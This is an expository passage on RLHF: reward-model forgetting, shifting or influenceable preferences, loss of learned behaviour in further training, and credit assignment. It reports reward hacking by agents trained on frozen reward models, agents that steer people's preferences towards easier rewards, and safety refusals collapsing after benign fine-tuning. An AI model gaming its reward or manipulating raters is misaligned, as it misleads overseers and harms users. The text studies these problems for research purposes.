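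Pooling the judgements means training on more examples each round. With one pass per round, four rounds of retraining on everything use 10,000 examples, compared with 4,000 for the latest judgements alone. After a hundred rounds the ratio is about fifty to one. Wolf and colleagues also tried keeping the old reward models and averaging their scores. With reward models of 70 million parameters, averaging gave no significant gain over the latest model alone. With 160 million parameters, it did nearly as well as pooling by the fourth round, but policy training then had to run every model.

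### Catastrophic reward forgetting

Developers often adapt an existing reward model with a few new judgements, and they may not have the data it was trained on. Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) found in *FLoRA* that adapting a model this way can ruin the original reward, an effect they call *catastrophic reward forgetting*.

For one task, in which a simulated robot arm has to close a drawer, Marta and colleagues first trained a reward model on 5,000 comparisons. To make the robot also keep its arm on the right, they then fine-tuned the whole reward model on 200 new comparisons from a synthetic oracle. When they mapped the predicted reward over many states and actions, only a narrow region still had a high reward. A policy trained on the fine-tuned model learns to avoid the left side but may, for example, push the table from the right instead of closing the drawer. The policies in these experiments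 were trained from scratch, so forgetting in the policy can't explain the poor results.

Their remedy, FLoRA, is a form of separate module. It freezes each weight matrix W₀ of the reward model's hidden layers and adds the product of two narrow matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, W₀ has 65,536 weights. B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they have 8,192 weights, an eighth as many. B starts at zero, so the reward model is unchanged at first. Removing the product BA later restores the original model exactly. But the robot trains on the combined reward, which can still be wrong. In another task, giving the added part more weight improved the new behaviour but worsened performance on the original task.

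Marta and colleagues compared FLoRA with fine-tuning the whole reward model on either the new comparisons alone or the new and old ones together. These are average returns over five runs with 200 new comparisons. The style score measures whether the arm stays on the right, and zero is the best possible score.

| Task and score | New comparisons only | New and old comparisons | FLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
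| Close a drawer: original task | 2,971 | 2,432 | 3,576 |
| Close a drawer: style | −18 | −29 | −94 |
| Press a button: original task | 210 | 1,035 | 1,044 |
| Press a button: style | −22 | −5 | −13 |
| Press a button behind a wall: original task | 393 | 952 | 1,134 |
| Press a button behind a wall: style | −18 | −7 | −14 |

In the button tasks, the results fit forgetting well. Fine-tuning on new comparisons alone was bad for both scores, and replaying the old ones recovered most of the original performance without FLoRA. The drawer results are less clear. With 200 comparisons, replay did not help, and FLoRA did better on the original task but much worse on style, so its advantage on the original task came partly from adapting less to the new comparisons. With 400, FLoRA scored 4,622 on the original task and −4 on style, compared with 3,412 and −11 for fine-tuning on new comparisons alone.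 Replay was in between on the original task, at 3,663. The scores varied a lot between runs, by around 1,000 in some of the drawer experiments, so the poor result for replay with 200 comparisons may be partly chance.

Marta and colleagues also measured how far each adapted reward in the drawer task was from the original, using a distance that ignores differences such as scale and potential shaping. The distance was 0.327 after fine-tuning on new comparisons alone, 0.311 with replay and 0.216 with FLoRA. The adapted reward should differ somewhat from the original, because the robot now has an additional goal.

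Like FLoRA, the existing method SURF helps without the old data. It creates extra training data by cropping labelled clips and adding comparisons that the reward model already predicts with confidence. With 200 comparisons, it scored 3,506 on the original drawer task, almost the same as FLoRA.

FLoRA did better than ordinary fine-tuning on real robots. A four-legged robot that had learned to follow a person was supposed to stay on one side of them. It came within half a metre of its target position in 65% of 20 trials with FLoRA, but in only 10% after fine-tuning. These percentages somewhat exaggerate the difference, because the robot's average closest distance was nearly the same, at 0.59 metres with FLoRA and 0.61 metres after fine-tuning. The difference was clearer when a robot arm had to close a real drawer. The arm pushed the drawer in by 2.58 centimetres with FLoRA and 0.05 centimetres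 after fine-tuning, though no method closed it completely.

Forgetting may be less severe when the new dataset is large and the old one is still available. *HPSv3++* (2026) adapts HPSv3, a reward model for generated images, to pictures from a newer generator. It trains on about 191,000 new comparisons with orthogonal gradient descent, using 285,000 old comparisons as the reference. Accuracy on old test comparisons fell only from 77.6% to 76.5%. On new comparisons, it rose from 67.2% to 74.7% for visual quality and from 67.4% to 79.8% for how well pictures matched their prompts. The main ablations include no run without orthogonal gradient descent, so they don't show how much forgetting it prevented.

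Retraining can be too expensive for very large models even if the data exist. *φ-DPO* (2026), a method for models that process both images and text, avoids a separate reward model partly because updating one at every stage of continual learning is "not feasible". Because φ-DPO builds on DPO, its policy is also the only learned record of what people prefer, and if the policy forgets, that record can be lost too. According to *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026), models that learn a series of tasks by reinforcement learning still suffer catastrophic forgetting.

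### Failures that are not forgetting

A reward model can also fail because it was never trained on the relevant judgements. When Christiano and colleagues collected labels only at the beginning of training, their agent played endless *Pong* rallies. This was not forgetting, because there were no later labels to overwrite the early ones.

Ibarz and colleagues found a similar problem even with judgements from an entire training run. They took the reward model from their best run in each game, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. Although this reward model was fully trained from the start, the new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model was still learning, and it did much worse in *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. In those three games, the predicted reward rose while the actual score collapsed, because the agent had found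 behaviour that the reward model overrated.

The frozen reward model could not forget earlier judgements, and it had trained on every stored judgement until it was frozen. The new agent probably learned differently and reached behaviour that nobody had judged. During normal training, raters can mark down such behaviour once it becomes common. Ibarz and colleagues saw lasting reward hacking only with frozen reward models, although scores sometimes dropped temporarily during normal training too.

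Researchers can test for forgetting by setting aside some early comparisons and checking whether the reward model predicts them less accurately after later training. If its accuracy falls, replay should help. Replay can't help with a kind of behaviour on which the model was never accurate, because the stored data contain no judgements about it.

### When old judgements are out of date

Replay relies on old judgements still being correct. In the drawer task of Marta and colleagues, this was only partly true. The old comparisons came from an oracle whose judgements didn't depend on which side the arm was on, so replaying them also trains the reward model to treat the side as irrelevant.

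People can also change their minds. Suppose they prefer response A to response B in 73% of 4,000 judgements, then come to prefer B equally strongly. After 1,000 new judgements, A has still won 64% of all comparisons, so a reward model that weights them equally still favours A. The two are tied only after 4,000 new judgements. If the reward model is trained on only the latest 3,000 judgements, as in Christiano and colleagues' Atari experiments, they are tied after 1,500 new judgements, and after 3,000 the training data reflects only the new preference.

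However, a fixed limit also discards judgements that people still hold. Some of these may concern rare situations that have not come up since. A more careful approach is to repeat old queries and compare the answers, but a different answer is not enough to show that a preference has changed. The simulated rater of Dwaracherla and colleagues had fixed preferences and still gave different answers to the same query 38% of the time. Only a higher rate of disagreement between old and new answers would suggest a change. If developers keep all judgements with their dates, they can give outdated ones less weight later, whereas they can't easily recover what a network has overwritten.

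The problem gets harder when the system changes what people want. In the column of five squares, suppose the agent is just below the top, and the person is equally likely to choose either end as the goal. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent gets a return of 1 if the person chooses the top and 0.81 if they choose the bottom, or about 0.91 on average. If the agent can persuade the person to want the top, it gets 1 for certain.

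Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, call a learning process *riggable* if an agent can steer it towards a reward that is easier to earn. They show that an agent that learns its reward while optimising it may even make choices that are worse under every reward function it considers possible. Christiano and colleagues' agents had little incentive to steer anyone, because they were trained only to raise the current predicted reward. The incentive is stronger when one episode includes both the persuasion and the judgement it affects, as in a long conversation that the user rates at the end.

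*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person's preferences as something the system's actions can change. Carroll and colleagues show that methods which assume fixed preferences may reward a system for influencing people in ways they would not want. A designer then has to decide whether to count the preferences from before or after the change, and more data cannot settle this choice. They compare eight definitions of what a system should aim for when preferences change, and find that each one either allows unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious.

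## Does further training erase behaviour learned from feedback?

Further training can erase behaviour that a policy learned from human feedback, even if the reward model is unchanged. Suppose a reward model correctly puts the reward of 1 on the bottom square of the column, and the agent has learned to go there. Its developers then train the same policy network on another task, which overwrites the weights that made the agent move down. The agent no longer goes to the bottom square, though the reward model would still score it correctly for doing so.

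This is a failure of retention in the policy. It matters for alignment, because users deal with the policy and never with the reward model, but the estimate of what people want is as good as before. Developers who have kept the reward model can train the behaviour back in without asking anyone for new judgements. (With DPO there is no separate reward model to keep.)

### The alignment tax

RLHF can itself damage what a language model learned earlier. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF to follow instructions, did worse on some standard language tests than the model it came from. They called this cost an *alignment tax*. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) measures such a loss as

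$$F = C(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - C(\pi)$$

where C is a model's average score on tests unrelated to the preference data. A model whose average falls from 62% to 58% has paid four points.

Ouyang and colleagues reduced the alignment tax by mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, a form of replay. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) combines a KL penalty with replay of data that only approximate the original training data. With a light penalty, models learned new material as well as they did in standard fine-tuning and forgot less than a seventh as much on average.

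### Refusals lost in later fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a finished chatbot for a special purpose, which puts the behaviour it learned from RLHF at risk. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several studies in which models became less safe after training on ordinary, harmless instruction data. According to *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), a model's refusal of harmful requests can collapse after as few as 100 harmless training examples.

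Researchers have proposed several causes. Safety training may mainly affect the first few tokens of a response, or only a small share of the weights. Models may also revert towards their pretrained behaviour, since pretraining involved far more data. *When Safety Routing Breaks* argues that fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism that directs harmful requests to a refusal, and that this also explains why refusals can be recovered. If so, fine-tuning does not erase most of what the model needs to refuse.

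Some further training does not weaken behaviour learned from feedback. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that models kept their safety behaviour on five benchmarks after reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, where a program checks the answers. It cites earlier work in which supervised fine-tuning and other kinds of reinforcement learning weakened that behaviour.

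### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, directly compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, with reinforcement learning. They used each method to train a three-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. The reinforcement learning used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. They then tested abilities the models already had, such as general knowledge, programming and following instructions for the language models, and opening and closing drawers for the robot-control models.

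They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between the new skill and older abilities. With reinforcement learning, the older abilities hardly changed as the new skill improved. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar skill only by losing older abilities, most sharply in mathematics. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also found that models from another family lost almost none of their ability to follow instructions when trained with reinforcement learning.

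Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting under either method. The best one was

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\,\sim\,\text{new task}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)\big]$$

where π₀ is the starting policy and π the trained one. The divergence is large if training has made responses improbable that the starting policy often gave. It requires only prompts from the new task, so developers can measure it without knowing which old abilities are at risk.

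The most thorough test used a small network that had to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even one, and any odd digit for an odd one. Forgetting meant getting worse at recognising clothes, which the network had also learned. The divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while changes in the weights accounted for at most 58%. In the language models, the divergence accounted for 71%.

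The digit task also shows how two equally accurate policies can differ in their distance from the start. Suppose the network sees a 4, and the person who labels the training data has written "8" for every even digit:

| Policy | Says "4" | Says "8" | Says "9" | Divergence from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 74% | 25% | 1% | 0.43 |
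| After supervised fine-tuning | 1% | 98% | 1% | 2.74 |

Both trained policies are right 99% of the time. Reinforcement learning samples answers from the current policy and makes the successful ones more likely, so "4" and "8" stay in the same proportion to each other. Supervised fine-tuning moves the policy towards the labels, however far they are from its current answers. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that sampling from a policy and keeping only the successes gives the policy closest to the original among all those that always succeed. Under further conditions, repeating this update leads to the successful policy closest to the starting one.

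Unlike supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning also makes wrong answers less likely, so Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether this was why it forgets less. On the chemistry questions, a method that sampled from the current policy but ignored its wrong answers retained old abilities about as well as full reinforcement learning. An offline method that did make wrong answers less likely resembled supervised fine-tuning. They also used supervised fine-tuning to train the digit network on labels chosen to keep it as close as possible to the starting network. It forgot even less than with reinforcement learning, which is strong evidence that distance from the starting network matters more than the algorithm.

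The theorem is narrower than the experiments might suggest. It concerns the divergence in the opposite direction, averaged over the new policy's responses, although in the digit task this predicted forgetting almost as well (93%). It also assumes that every response either succeeds or fails, which leaves many equally good policies. A reward model gives graded scores, so without a KL penalty the best policy would always give the top-scoring response, however rare it was at the start. RLHF therefore probably depends more on the penalty to limit forgetting than these experiments did.

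### Other explanations for the gap

A high learning rate can make supervised fine-tuning look worse than it has to. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) studied distillation, in which a student model imitates a teacher's probabilities. Training the student on its own text gave no consistent protection against forgetting, and the learning rate mattered much more. This doesn't contradict Shenfeld and colleagues, because in distillation the teacher determines the target whoever writes the text, so the student's own samples can't lead it to a closer solution. Shenfeld and colleagues also tried many settings for both methods, so a badly chosen learning rate is unlikely to explain their whole result.

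The source of the demonstrations matters too. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) used demonstrations from a Qwen model to train a smaller Qwen model and a Gemma model. The Gemma model forgot much more broadly, while the smaller Qwen model beat the models trained by reinforcement learning on a difficult science test outside its training. Even correct demonstrations can do harm, because a model learns their style along with their content. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proves this for a simple model that outputs a single token.

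*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that the divergence does not fully predict forgetting in a model trained on science questions. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's internal circuits than supervised fine-tuning did, but learned the new task more slowly.

### Five unfamiliar tasks in a row

*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* challenges the idea that reinforcement learning naturally resists forgetting. One earlier study had tested a model on datasets two to seven years older than the model. Similar material may have appeared in the model's pretraining data, making those datasets easier to retain. The paper therefore introduces a benchmark of five tasks with images, released between May and October 2025, and trains vision-language models on them one after another. The tasks cover medical questions, navigation, geometry, visual puzzles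 and financial charts.

These results are for a model with four billion parameters. Shenfeld and colleagues used the GRPO algorithm, and GSPO is a later variant.

| Method | Average accuracy just after learning each task | Average accuracy at the end | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% | 22.5 |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 10.9 |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 14.1 |

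Performance on a single task could fall far more. With GSPO, a two-billion-parameter model reached 68% in navigation but ended at 21%. With supervised fine-tuning, it fell from 64% to 3%. Abilities the models had before training on the five tasks also declined. The larger model's average on eleven other measures fell from 59.5% to 53.1% with GRPO, 50.9% with GSPO and 44.9% with supervised fine-tuning.

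Both papers report that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, GRPO and GSPO lost roughly half to two thirds as much as supervised fine-tuning at all three model sizes. The papers disagree about whether the remaining loss is small. Shenfeld and colleagues trained on one new task at a time, while the models in the later paper learned five in a row. Five tasks probably move a policy further from its starting point than one does, so under Shenfeld and colleagues' law we should expect more forgetting.

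The newer benchmark's correct answers were generally less predictable to an untrained copy of the model, which suggests that the material was less familiar. But its tasks also differ from the older ones in kind and difficulty, so the results do not establish that the age of the older datasets hid forgetting. Dataset age may also have hidden forgetting in the work of Shenfeld and colleagues, whose tests of older language abilities date from 2019 to 2023.

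The papers also measure the divergence on different data. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* measures it on prompts from the old task, and proves that the loss of reward there is at most

$$B\,\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar D}$$

where B is the range of possible rewards, H the maximum length of a response in tokens, and D̄ the average divergence per token. With rewards between 0 and 1 and responses of 200 tokens, a divergence of 0.0001 per token guarantees a loss of at most 0.1. At 0.01 the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing. Shenfeld and colleagues' law gives no guarantee, but it needs no old prompts. Divergence on the new task can stand in for divergence on the old one only if the two tasks are similar enough.

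For this reason, the paper argues that the usual KL penalty, which applies to prompts from the current task, does little to prevent forgetting. Its figures don't clearly support this. With the penalty, GRPO lost 6.5 points to forgetting instead of 10.9 in the four-billion-parameter model, and 6.5 instead of 11.6 in the smaller one. But the smaller model also learned less with the penalty, so its final average accuracy was lower than without it.

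The paper's own remedy, CPO, finds the weights that moved most during earlier tasks and penalises further changes to them. It reduced the four-billion-parameter model's loss to 2.4 points without storing old data. Protecting randomly chosen weights hardly helped. In the smallest model, CPO helped only modestly, with a loss of 11.5 points compared with 14.8 for GSPO.

### Preparing a policy for later training

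CPO works only if whoever does the later training uses it. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, instead changed the original RLHF so that its results would survive ordinary fine-tuning by someone else. They built their method, FRPO, in three steps:

1. Consider every policy Q that later training might produce, assuming only that its average KL divergence from the current policy is at most ρ.
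2. Find the lowest expected reward among these policies.
3. Train the current policy to make that lowest reward as high as possible, with the usual KL penalty towards the model from before RLHF.

Trying out every possible Q would be hopeless, but the worst one has a simple form. It multiplies the probability of each response by a factor proportional to exp(−r/λ), so responses with low rewards become more common. The number λ depends on ρ, and Sabbaghi and colleagues treat it as a setting. Apart from the KL penalty, the policy then has to maximise

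$$-\lambda \,\log\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}\big]$$

If λ is very large, this is the ordinary average reward. A small λ gives bad responses much more weight. Suppose one policy always earns 0.7, while another earns 1 three quarters of the time and 0 otherwise. The second has the higher average, 0.75, so ordinary RLHF selects it. With λ = 0.2, the second policy scores 0.27 and the first still scores 0.7, so FRPO selects the first.

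Rare failures are also harder for later training to bring back. Raising the probability of a bad response from 25% to 50% takes a divergence of 0.14, while raising it from 1% to 50% takes a divergence of 1.61.

Sabbaghi and colleagues trained two models with about seven billion parameters on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, using automated scores for safety and helpfulness. Models trained with FRPO and GRPO reached similar safety. After supervised fine-tuning on general instructions or school mathematics, the FRPO models refused more harmful requests than the GRPO models. The FRPO models still learned from the new training. One improved from 48.7% to 56.2% on the mathematics problems, and its GRPO counterpart from 48.4% to 55.5%. The researchers used the same safety scorer before and after fine-tuning, so the decline in scores came from changes in the policies.

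FRPO also preserved a skill unrelated to safety. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained a model on mathematics, which raised its accuracy on a standard test from 56.6% to about 73%, then fine-tuned it on programming. The GRPO version's accuracy fell to 42.3%, well below the original 56.6%, while the best FRPO version still scored 64.5%. Both improved about equally at programming.

The choice of λ matters, since the best value was 0.2 for safety and 2 for mathematics. Sabbaghi and colleagues derive a rule of thumb, the standard deviation of the reward divided by √(2ρ), which gives values close to these. However, they use the divergence per token for ρ, while the derivation uses the divergence of whole responses, so the close match supports the theory less than it seems to.

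FRPO helped less when the later training was reinforcement learning for helpfulness. All the models became less safe, partly because they learned to write longer and more detailed responses, including to harmful requests. Smaller values of λ preserved more safety but made the models somewhat less helpful. The helpfulness reward favoured behaviour that the earlier reward had penalised, whereas the score from a program that checks mathematics does not depend on whether a model refuses harmful requests.

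Robust training also preserves whatever the original reward favoured, including its mistakes. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) points out that regulations, cultural norms and newly discovered failures can change what developers want from a model after training. Developers then need to remove some of the old behaviour, but neither the divergence from the old policy nor FRPO's objective distinguishes what they want to remove from what they want to keep.

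## How is one judgement divided among many actions?

Credit assignment comes up twice in RLHF. First, the reward model has to learn which steps of a clip made a person prefer it, and mistakes here change the inferred reward. Then the policy has to learn which of its actions led to a high predicted reward, which is an optimisation problem.

### How an agent assigns credit

The simplest method credits every action with the whole return that followed it. This is correct on average but very noisy. Suppose an episode has 500 independent choices, each adding 1 to the return or subtracting 1. The better option in the first choice is worth 2 more than the worse one, but the other 499 choices make the return vary with a standard deviation of about 22. It takes about 2,000 episodes for the difference between the two options to reach twice its standard error, compared with 36 if each episode has only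 10 choices.

*Temporal-difference learning* avoids waiting for the outcome. After each step, it compares the old estimate of value with the reward just received plus the estimate for the next state:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

If δ is positive, the step went better than expected. Suppose all estimates in the column of five squares start at zero, and the agent walks from the centre to the goal in two steps. The first step has an error of zero, because it leads to a square whose estimate is still zero. The last step has an error of 1, so the estimate for the square above the goal rises. The centre gets no credit until the next attempt. If the goal were 100 steps away, credit would take about 100 successful attempts to reach the start. Each error depends on a single move and so has little noise, but it is biased as long as the estimates are wrong.

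Most current algorithms mix the two methods. *Generalised advantage estimation*, which *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) introduced, adds up the errors of all later steps with shrinking weights:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

With λ = 0, the formula counts only the next step, and with λ = 1, it gives the full return minus the estimated value. Lambert gives 0.95 as a common default for language models, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends the same value as a starting point. The best choice can change during training. In experiments with simulated robots, *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (2017) found that lower values of λ gave faster progress at first, while higher values gave better final policies.

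A discount γ below 1 biases the result even if the value estimates are perfect, whereas λ below 1 biases it only if they are inaccurate. The bias from λ matters for a chatbot that gets one score after 500 tokens. With λ = 0.95 and no discounting, the error at the last token enters the first token's advantage with a weight of less than one in a hundred billion. The first token can therefore get credit only through the value network. If the network has learned that a certain opening usually leads to good responses, its estimate rises when the opening appears, and the opening gets credit. Otherwise the opening gets almost none, however much it contributed.

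### Why long delays hurt

*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes two reasons why an outcome may come late. In some tasks, an action leads to reward only if the right actions follow. Picking up a key is useless to an agent that never opens the door, so the value of picking it up depends on whether the agent later learns to open the door. In other tasks, nothing the agent does between the action and the outcome matters, but the agent has to discover this from a rapidly growing number of possible histories.

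Discounting and λ both favour recent actions, whether or not those actions mattered. One alternative looks back from the outcome. Pignatelli and colleagues describe the *hindsight advantage*, which for an episode with return z is

$$\left(1-\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{P(a\mid s,z)}\right) z$$

Here P is the probability that the agent took action a, given that the episode ended with return z. Suppose the agent picks up the key in 20% of episodes, and these are exactly the episodes in which it opens the door and earns a return of 1. Picking up the key then gets a credit of 1 − 0.2/1 = 0.8, no matter how much later the door opens. A pointless jump that the agent makes half the time, whether or not it opens the door, gets 1 − 0.5/0.5 = 0. P is difficult to learn because doing so also requires relating actions to distant outcomes.

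*Reward redistribution* instead changes when the reward arrives. In 2019 Arjona-Medina and colleagues introduced RUDDER, which trains a network to predict the final return from the episode so far and rewards each step with the change in that prediction. In the key example, the prediction rises from 0.2 to 1 when the agent picks up the key, so the agent immediately receives a reward of 0.8. Pignatelli and colleagues note that researchers still disagree on how to define credit mathematically, and leave open which measure is best for a given problem.

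### Dividing one answer among the steps of a clip

A reward model also has to divide credit, because it learns from judgements of whole clips but gives a reward to every step. Suppose people prefer one two-step clip to another with a probability of 0.73. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this implies only that the preferred clip's partial return is higher by 1. If the other clip has rewards of (0, 0), the preferred one could have (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) or (0, 1).

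Overlapping clips often make it possible to work out how much each step contributed, since the same step appears alongside different ones. But some errors remain. For example, suppose a reward model for the column of squares scores each move by the square it lands on. In the winning clip, the agent moves from the centre to the square above the goal and then onto the goal. The true rewards for these two moves are 0 and 1, but the reward model has learned 0.5 for each.

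The reward model can also fit a clip in which the agent steps down from the centre and back up again, for a total reward of zero. It does so by subtracting 0.5 for the step back to the centre, which cancels the error on the step down. More generally, if the squares are numbered from the top, the model can add an extra 0.5 for landing on an even square and subtract 0.5 for landing on an odd one. Every two-step clip contains one landing of each kind, so the errors always cancel. Comparisons of three-step clips would reveal them, because those clips contain two landings of one kind and one of the other.

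The mistake is harmless here because, with a discount factor of 0.9, the agent gets 0.95 for walking from the centre to the goal and only 0.26 for stepping back and forth forever. But an error of 2.2 instead of 0.5 would fit the two-step comparisons equally well, and the agent would then do best by never finishing. In an Atari game, situations recur at irregular intervals, so such a regular pattern is unlikely to remain consistent with comparisons of many 25-step clips.

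The reward model generalises from similar steps where the comparisons don't settle how to divide the reward, and this can credit the wrong cause. Imagine a warehouse robot that beeps whenever its gripper closes on a parcel. Every winning clip contains both the beep and the grasp, and their rewards must add up to 1. Suppose the reward model is a weighted sum of the two features, and training penalises the squares of the weights, a form of regularisation that Christiano and colleagues also used. If both features are equally strong in the input, each earns 0.5. If the beep is twice as strong, the weights are 0.4 for the beep and 0.2 for the grasp, so the beep earns 0.8 and the grasp 0.2.

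An agent that finds a way to beep with an empty gripper would then earn 0.8 each time. More clips of successful grasps can't correct this, because they always contain both events. Online feedback can correct it once people see the robot beeping without a parcel and reject those clips. Dividing credit wrongly is an inference problem, and it may also have contributed to the reward hacking that Ibarz and colleagues saw with frozen reward models, but their experiment does not show whether it did.

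### How long should a clip be?

With shorter clips, each judgement is divided among fewer actions, and a judgement of a single step doesn't need to be divided at all. Christiano and colleagues tested this in their simulated robot tasks by replacing clips with single frames. Performance differed greatly, and they concluded that single frames would have needed significantly more comparisons to match the results from clips. In general, longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame.

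Longer clips probably help less per frame because a comparison yields one answer however long the clips are. Neighbouring frames are also similar, so each additional one gives the reward model less new information. Longer clips help more per clip partly because raters needed some time just to understand what was happening in a short one. For longer clips, the time they took grew roughly in proportion to length. Christiano and colleagues tried to choose the shortest length at which this held. The robot clips lasted 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 steps depending on the task.

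Akrour and colleagues had earlier asked people to compare whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues used short clips instead, and collected about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human time. But short clips can be hard to judge. With human raters, their agent never got past the first level of *Q\*bert*, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

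The instructions to raters also affected how they combined the steps of a clip into one judgement. For a robot arm that should touch a target, raters were told to judge a clip where the arm was near the target and then far away as worse than one where it stayed at a middling distance. This ranking is correct if the penalty grows with the square of the distance. Distances of 0 and 2 then give a total penalty of 4, while two steps at a distance of 1 give a total of 2. If the penalty were the distance itself, the two clips would be equal. Without this instruction, raters might have judged the same clips differently, and the reward model would then have learned different step rewards.

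More detailed feedback did not clearly help. Christiano and colleagues also trained reward models on the exact total reward of each clip, which a program supplied. This worked much worse than comparisons in the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied widely. In Atari, where they reduced rewards essentially to their sign, neither method was consistently better.

### When a learned reward beats the true one

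Dividing credit imprecisely can even be useful. In the simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 1,400 synthetic labels did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped, because the reward model gives positive rewards to behaviour that usually comes before high reward.

Suppose a robot has to lean forward before it can run faster, but the true reward gives it nothing for leaning. Clips that contain both movements have a higher total reward than clips with neither, so the reward model may credit the leaning as well as the speed. The agent then gets some reward for leaning before it has learned to run, which shortens the delay between action and reward.

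Human foresight can't explain this result, because the synthetic oracle always preferred the clip with the higher total of true reward and ignored what happened after the clip ended. Any shaping must have come from how the reward model fitted those totals. It did not make training uniformly easier, since agents with learned rewards tended to learn less steadily. Christiano and colleagues also kept the predicted rewards at a constant spread, which may have helped the learning algorithm, and none of their ablations separates this effect from shaping.

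The robot that leans and the robot that beeps both get misplaced credit because the comparisons don't distinguish between two events that occur together until the agent produces one without the other. Leaning helps because it leads to speed, whereas an empty beep leads to nothing.

### A response as a single action

For chatbots, many developers avoid dividing the score at all. They treat the whole response as one action with one reward. REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, then raises or lowers the response's probability according to how far its score R lies above or below a baseline b:

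$$(R-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x) \;=\; (R-b)\sum_t \nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})$$

The right-hand side shows that this is the same update as giving every token the advantage R − b. Treating the response as one action therefore still leaves a credit assignment problem, which is handled by averaging over many samples. A useless phrase appears in both good and bad responses, so the increases and decreases in its probability tend to cancel.

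In *Back to Basics* (2024), Ahmadian and colleagues argued that REINFORCE is good enough for RLHF because a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible continuations, which makes training less noisy than it is for an agent that starts from scratch. They reported that REINFORCE and its variant RLOO outperformed PPO, even though PPO uses an additional value network.

*S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) emphasises the problems with a shared score. If the value estimates are poor, nearly all tokens in a response get advantages with the same sign, and long responses produce larger updates than short ones. Both views can be right, since an update that is correct on average may still need many samples.

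### Sharing out the score of a response

Several methods try to reduce that number by dividing the reward model's score among parts of the response. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint profit among players, and treats the response's tokens, phrases or sentences as the players. The reward model scores versions of the response with some of these segments left blank. Each segment's share is the average change in score when it is added, taken over all orders in which the segments could be added.

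Suppose a film review has two segments, "slow at first" and "but deeply moving". The whole review scores 3, the first segment alone −2, the second alone 3, and an empty response 0. Adding "slow at first" changes the score by −2 if it comes first and by 0 if it comes second, so its share is the average, −1. Adding "but deeply moving" changes the score by 3 if it comes first and by 5 if it comes second, so its share is 4. The shares add up to 3, the score of the whole review, and "slow at first" gets a negative share even though the review as a whole did well.

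Calculating each segment's exact share of the reward would require about a million versions of a response with 20 segments. Cao and colleagues therefore group segments by grammar and approximate the shares, so that the number of versions grows only with the square of the number of segments. Each segment gets its share when the model finishes writing that segment.

They compared SCAR with PPO on the undivided score and with a version that spreads the score evenly over all tokens. These are average scores on test prompts, over five runs:

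| Task | Whole score at the end | Score spread evenly | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Following instructions | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

Spreading the score evenly gives the policy earlier rewards but no information about which tokens mattered. This accounted for about a third of SCAR's gain on film reviews and almost none on summaries, and it hurt performance on instructions. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from how SCAR divides the score. Language model judges also preferred SCAR to ordinary PPO in 61.2% of comparisons on summaries and 56.3% on instructions. However, because SCAR's calculation takes time, dividing the score among single tokens gave less reward per hour of computing on summaries than an older method based on the reward model's attention weights. Dividing it among phrases gave more than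 the older method.

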